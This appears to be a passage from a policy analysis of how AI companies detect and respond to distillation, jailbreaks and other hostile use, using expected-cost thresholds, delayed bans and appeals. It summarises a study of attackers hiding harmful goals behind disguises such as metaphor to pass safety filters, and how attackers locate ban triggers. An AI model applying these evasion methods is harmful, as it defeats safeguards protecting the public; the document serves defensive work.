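The US companies' best answer is that the methods differed. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude used fraudulent accounts to get round its terms and regional restrictions. This distinction is reasonable, but it reduces the offence to using fake accounts and breaking contracts, which sounds much less serious than theft. Public naming works partly through shame, and a company loses little reputation over something its accusers also seem to do.

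### What happened after the accusations

Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February 2026. The White House memo followed in April, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot then extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, which came out in July. Kratsios had made the same accusation over the summer, before the agencies did.

Allowing for the suspension of Fable 5 in June, Moonshot can have had at most about five weeks of access to it before releasing K3. That may have been enough for post-training, the stage in which a developer refines how a finished base model performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that data from other models matters most directly at this stage.

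Anthropic says Alibaba also began a large campaign in May, a few weeks after the memo. If these accusations are correct, neither public naming nor a diplomatic protest stopped companies that had a strong reason to copy.

This doesn't show that the accusations had no effect. If Moonshot sent one million queries but would have sent two million had it not been named, naming it halved the copying, but outsiders would see only the one million. There is no comparable company that Anthropic caught but didn't name. Companies that considered copying and decided against it don't appear in anyone's figures.

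The episode also tested only accusations. Nobody had fined or sanctioned Moonshot for copying, so it had little reason to expect a penalty next time. Blacklisting companies for copying might have more effect, or might only convince them that they had nothing left to lose.

The clearest reported change in behaviour came from technical defences. Reuters' sources said that better safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's development and were part of the reason Z.AI had not released its GLM-5.5 model on schedule in November. The sources were few and anonymous, and limits on computing power were affecting both companies at about the same time. If the accounts are accurate, the safeguards worked by reducing the data the companies could get, not by making them fear a penalty, and Moonshot looked for data elsewhere.

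### Evidence from other cybercrime

Researchers have measured deterrence more carefully for older kinds of computer crime. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for intruders to break into. Some of the computers, chosen at random, showed a legal warning once an intruder was inside. The researchers recorded 1,058 break-ins in one experiment with 86 computers and 3,768 in a second with 502.

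Intruders who saw the warning stayed for a shorter time, but it didn't make them leave immediately or make break-ins less frequent. The warning shortened repeat visits less if the computer had a fast connection, perhaps because such a computer is worth more to an intruder.

An AI company could tell flagged users that it has noticed them. If those users reacted as the intruders did, a distiller might collect less data in each session, but a warning would do little about a jailbreak that had already produced the harmful answer. This study provides the strongest evidence of the three because it used random assignment. However, it covers only what happened on its own machines, so it can't show whether the intruders broke into fewer computers elsewhere.

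Two other studies look at "booters", websites that flood a target with traffic for a fee, often a few tens of dollars a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) analysed five years of attack records. It used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks would have happened without each police action, and compared this estimate with the number recorded.

Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader actions had longer-lasting effects. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after a forum closed the market where many booters advertised. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of several sites, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. The UK's National Crime Agency bought search adverts to warn potential customers that booters are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped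 growing during that campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise.

Anh Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022. The first wave of seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, but the second had hardly any effect. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second came back, typically within two days. The overall reduction in attacks lasted six weeks at most. But the returning sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before, and some operators left the business.

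Neither booter study had a randomly chosen comparison group, so other events may have caused part of the changes. The police actions also combined taking sites down with punishing their owners, so the number of attacks doesn't show whether customers stopped because they were afraid or because they had no site to use.

Criminal resellers such as Storm-2139 are the closest match to booters because both sell a cheap service to many customers through a website that police or a court can seize. The booter results suggest that seizing a reseller's website might disrupt it for weeks, and that coordinated action against several resellers at once would do more than a single lawsuit. They also suggest that a reseller that comes back under a new address may lose most of its customers.

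The comparison with booter customers is much weaker for a company that copies a model. Many booter customers are young people who live where the police can reach them, and they may lose interest after one warning. An AI company in Beijing has money, lawyers and a commercial reason to continue, and its government rejects the accusation. The company also has more to lose than a booter customer, but only if someone can impose a penalty.

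## Choosing a response when the goal is uncertain

An operator seldom knows for certain that a user is hostile. It usually has only a probability, such as the 0.66 chance that a flag is right in the earlier example, and has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. A mild response can be worth using on fairly weak evidence, but a harsh one needs much stronger evidence.

### The threshold for acting

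Let *p* be the probability that the user is hostile, *H* the harm a response averts if they are, and *C* what it costs them if they are honest. On average, the response averts harm of *pH* and imposes a cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth using if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* credits the classic version to Pauker and Kassirer. The harm of treating a healthy patient or leaving a sick one untreated is partly a matter of judgement. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, that judgement varies between doctors and between patients. Two AI companies could likewise reasonably respond differently to the same evidence.

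Suppose, with made-up numbers, that throttling an account does 1 unit of harm if the user is honest and prevents 10 if the user is an attacker, while suspending it does 50 and prevents 20. Throttling is then justified when *p*, the probability that the user is an attacker, is above 1/11, or about 0.09, and suspension only when *p* is above 50/70, or about 0.71. At *p* = 0.66, the expected benefit is 0.66 × 10 − 0.34 × 1 ≈ 6.3 for throttling and 0.66 × 20 − 0.34 × 50 = −3.8 for suspension, so the operator should throttle the account but not suspend it.

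The threshold of 0.71 comes from comparing suspension only with doing nothing. At *p* = 0.75, suspension is better than no response, but throttling is better still. With these costs, suspension is the best choice only when *p* is above about 0.83.

*H* can vary a lot between cases. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives the example of a €1,000 bank transfer with a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent, which the bank should treat as fraud because so much money is at stake. Similarly, an AI company could act on weaker evidence against an agent that can send payments than against a chatbot without tools.

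Some defences affect every user, such as replacing a classifier with one that is harder to fool but less accurate. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when this is worthwhile. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the loss of accuracy should not exceed the original accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. A model that is 95 per cent accurate could therefore give up at most 0.95 percentage points if 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation would allow a loss of almost nine points.

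### When the probability is wrong

The rule works only if *p* is accurate. About two-thirds of the users to whom a detector gives a probability of 0.66 should turn out to be hostile. An operator can check this against past cases, but only if it knows which users were hostile.

In Lee's simulation, 77 per cent of the detector's flags were correct according to the true labels, but only 36 per cent were correct according to the labels a safety team would have. Both figures are for a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which corresponds to a slightly different cut-off under each set of labels. Given the costs above, an operator would judge suspension better than doing nothing if it believed the first figure, but not if it believed the second. Throttling is justified under either figure, so mild responses are also safer when the operator doesn't trust its own estimate.

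*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), on fraudulent bank account applications, cites earlier work showing that the theoretical relationship between costs and threshold doesn't always hold in practice. An operator can try several thresholds on past cases and see which would have cost least. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on computer security alerts, adds a safety rule that a person also reviews very uncertain cases slightly below the threshold.

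### Several possible goals

When an attacker could have more than one goal, the operator can calculate the expected cost of each response and choose the lowest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends this approach for classifiers.

The table uses made-up costs for a user who may be honest, copying the model or trying to write malware. In both estimates, the chance that the user is honest is 34 per cent. The chance of copying is 60 per cent and of malware 6 per cent in the first estimate, and the reverse in the second.

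| Response | Cost if honest | Cost if copying | Cost if writing malware | Expected cost, copying likelier | Expected cost, malware likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 100 | 21.0 | 61.5 |
| Throttling | 1 | 15 | 95 | **15.0** | 58.2 |
| Refusing requests for attack code | 4 | 24 | 10 | 16.4 | **8.8** |
| Suspension | 50 | 5 | 5 | 20.3 | 20.3 |

Throttling is best if the user is probably copying the model, and refusing is best if they are probably writing malware, even though the user is equally likely to be hostile in both cases.

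The best response is sometimes the one suited to a less probable goal. With these figures, refusing becomes better than throttling once the probability of malware exceeds about 7 per cent, even though copying is still about eight times as likely at that point. If the possible goal were a biological weapon, a mistake would be so harmful that a tiny probability could justify refusing.

For the same reason, the detector with the best average score may be the wrong one for a particular company. In Lee's tests, the rule that did best on average had an F1 score of 0.38 for bot farms. Another rule scored 0.70 for bot farms but only 0.02 for distillation. A company that mostly has trouble with fake accounts might still prefer the second rule.

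The estimated goal also determines who should handle the case. Lee would send suspected distillation to legal and policy staff, jailbreaks to the safety team, and stolen access keys to the security team.

### The researcher and the security tester

Lee compares a simulated distiller with an honest heavy user. The two have similar numbers of sessions a day (four and five) and requests per session (33 and 25). The distiller differs in using a program to send nearly all its requests, at regular intervals, from a few templates and across many subjects. But a researcher who runs a standard test on a model does the same.

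Copying a model takes many queries, so the operator has time to throttle the researcher's account for a day and ask what the project is. A researcher can often name a university and a published test, and may need only a few thousand answers. If the account keeps sending queries long after the test should have ended, the operator has a reason to review it again.

A security tester who asks for code to break into a server is harder to handle, because the next answer could do serious harm. The tester's explanation is weak evidence of their goal. Lee notes that the person who broke into Mexican government systems told Claude they were working for a bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

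Suppose 80 per cent of genuine testers give such an explanation and 60 per cent of criminals do. Hearing it would lower the probability that the user is a criminal only from 66 to 59 per cent. Suppose instead that the operator asks for proof that the server's owner has agreed to the test, and that 70 per cent of genuine testers can provide it but only 1 per cent of criminals can fake it. Proof that looks valid would lower the probability from 66 to about 3 per cent. Until the proof arrives, the operator can refuse the attack code and still answer ordinary programming questions.

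### Acting at once or waiting

Acting immediately limits the harm, but waiting may let the operator find the attacker's other accounts. Suppose an operator has found one of 40 accounts, each of which does one unit of harm a day. Closing that account immediately prevents three units of harm over the next three days. If watching it for those three days reveals the other 39, closing all 40 at that point prevents an extra 39 units a day, which makes up for the wait in about two hours. The advantage disappears if the attacker can replace all 40 just as quickly.

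Lee's simulation includes another reason to close linked accounts together. It assumes that when skilled attackers lose some accounts, they shift the work to the rest, which can take on up to three times their normal load. Closing half the accounts then doesn't slow the campaign, because the others double their activity. The campaign slows only after more than two-thirds are gone. Nobody has shown that real attackers behave this way.

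Operators can't wait for certainty, though. In the simulation, a distillation campaign is typically over before a confirmed label arrives.

Waiting to ban attackers also makes it harder for them to work out what gave them away. Suppose an attacker suspects that one of eight habits triggers a ban. By changing half of the remaining suspected habits at a time, they can find the right one in three rounds. This takes three days if bans come within a day, but six weeks if they come after two weeks.

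A response the attacker doesn't notice, such as altered answers, can also produce evidence. *Adversarial Treatment To Machine Learning Model Adversary* (2020), a patent application by Kesarwani, Mehta and colleagues at IBM, describes giving each user suspected of copying the model answers with a different set of errors. If a copy later makes one of these sets of errors, the operator can tell which suspect made it.

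### What online games suggest

Companies that run online games have more public experience with delayed bans than AI companies do. Riot Games' *Vanguard x VALORANT* explains why the company often waits before banning a cheater it has already detected. If bans were immediate, the developers of cheating software could change their program, open a new account and see whether it got banned. The company admits that some honest players have to put up with the cheater in the meantime.

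Cheaters in Riot Games' League of Legends used to play more than 45 matches before the company banned them. They now play fewer than ten, and Riot says most of the remaining delay is deliberate. It apparently considers a short delay enough to hide its detection methods, but it has not published a comparison of how long they keep working with and without the delay.

Activision, which makes Call of Duty, tries to limit the harm from cheaters it has detected but not yet banned. Its Damage Shield protects other players from a detected cheater while the company collects data for its next wave of bans (Activision, 2022). Activision (2023) says it removes many cheaters immediately but keeps some in the game, under restrictions, to study their accounts and machines. An AI company could similarly leave a suspected distiller's account open but throttle it.

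The comparison is weaker for dangerous requests, because a spoiled match does far less damage than, say, an attack on a hospital.

Banning accounts in waves also concentrates mistaken bans in a short period. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Bans Nearly 100,000 Cheaters Over Two Days* reports that the game company Valve banned about 90,000 accounts on 18 and 19 July, up from 1,000 to 2,000 a day. These figures come from an outside tracking site. If only 1 per cent of the bans had been wrong, about 900 innocent people would have lost their accounts within two days.

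One fault can also affect many honest users at once. HotHardware's *Valve Counter Strike 2 Ban Wave Obliterates Seemingly Innocent Accounts* describes an earlier case in which a new feature in AMD's graphics software changed how the game ran, and Valve's system wrongly flagged it as cheating. In January 2026, players again complained of wrongful bans, including someone who had helped make one of the game's new maps. PCGamesN, in *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players*, could not confirm that these players were innocent, and Valve had not commented.

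### Attackers who anticipate the response

The threshold rule treats *p* as fixed, but attackers can lower it by hiding their goal. *Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker disguises a harmful goal with a "skill" such as metaphor, for instance by asking for a hateful letter written as an extended metaphor. A language model answers, and the defender's filter uses both the request and the answer to decide whether to block them. The defender has a limited capacity *c*, the sum of the filter's accuracies over all combinations of goal and skill. The defender decides how to divide this capacity among the combinations, and the attacker then looks for those on which the filter is least accurate.

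The defender's best plan for any one goal is to protect equally against all disguises, because the attacker would exploit any gap. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attacker's success rate is then

1 − (*c* / *S*) × Σ *pᵢ*²,

where *S* is the number of disguises and *pᵢ* the probability of goal *i*. With two equally likely goals, ten disguises and a capacity of 10, the attacker succeeds half the time. With 20 disguises, the rate rises to 75 per cent. If the attacker instead combines two of the original ten, there are 45 possible pairs, and the rate rises to 89 per cent.

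The formula is correct when all goals are equally likely, but not in general. If the two goals have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives a success rate of 32 per cent. The defender could reduce this to 20 per cent by using all its capacity on the more common goal. The main conclusion still holds, since more disguises always help the attacker.

Wu and colleagues then let the defender mislead the attacker. When the attacker tests the filter, the defender lets some harmful requests through but returns useless answers, so that a well-defended combination looks like a weak spot. The attacker concentrates on that combination, so the defender has to guard only one disguise per goal. In the example with ten disguises, the defender would have enough capacity to block every attack.

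The tests covered four language models, using 100 harmful requests and ten disguises. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each answer helped with the hidden goal. With GPT-4, 52 per cent of attempts passed the filter and produced a helpful answer, compared with 31 per cent for the best of four earlier attacks. With GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 20 per cent with two disguises to 45 per cent with ten, as the theory predicts. Misleading the attacker cut success rates by 40 to 71 per cent. A 40 per cent cut would bring GPT-4's rate down to about 31 per cent.

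That last result shows less than it seems to. The researchers made the attacker use the combinations that the filter already handled best, rather than trying to fool the attacker. All four models were also old by the time of the study, and the judge rated 12 per cent of unhelpful answers as helpful.

Several assumptions of the game also fail in practice. It has no honest users, so the defender loses nothing by blocking a request, and *C* is effectively zero. The attacker's goals are fixed, whereas a real attacker may switch to one that the operator guards less well. In the model, the defender must also divide capacity between disguises, but learning one disguise can help a filter recognise others, as Peng and colleagues found with altered jailbreaks.

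### Human review and appeals

A person who checks a case before a suspension can spare many honest users. In the first example, suspension at *p* = 0.66 did more harm than good. Suppose a reviewer correctly recognises 90 per cent of hostile users and 90 per cent of honest ones, and each review costs 2. The expected benefit of suspending only the users the reviewer considers hostile is

0.66 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.34 × 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 8.2,

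which is better than the 6.3 from throttling.

*FraudFox* (2026), a system for checking online orders, includes the cost of an investigation in its decision, so whether it investigates an order depends on the order's price and the probability of fraud. An AI company could likewise reserve its reviewers for cases where a mistake would do serious harm. The detector in the earlier example flags 288 of every 10,000 sessions. With a million sessions a day and ten minutes per review, checking every flag would take 600 people working eight hours a day.

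Appeals can reduce the harm from a wrongful suspension. If a quick appeal cut that harm from 50 to 15, the threshold for suspension would fall from 0.71 to 0.43. At *p* = 0.66, suspension would have an expected benefit of 8.1 and would again be better than throttling. But attackers can appeal too. If 20 per cent of them got their accounts back, and suspension averted 20 per cent less harm as a result, its expected benefit would fall to 5.5 and throttling would be better.

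The operator has to give users some idea of what they are suspected of, or honest ones can't defend themselves. For example, it can say that an account appears to be collecting answers in bulk, without revealing that the regular timing of the requests raised suspicion. If many users appeal at once, the operator should look for a shared cause, such as a software update. It could then restore all the affected accounts, including those of people who never appealed.
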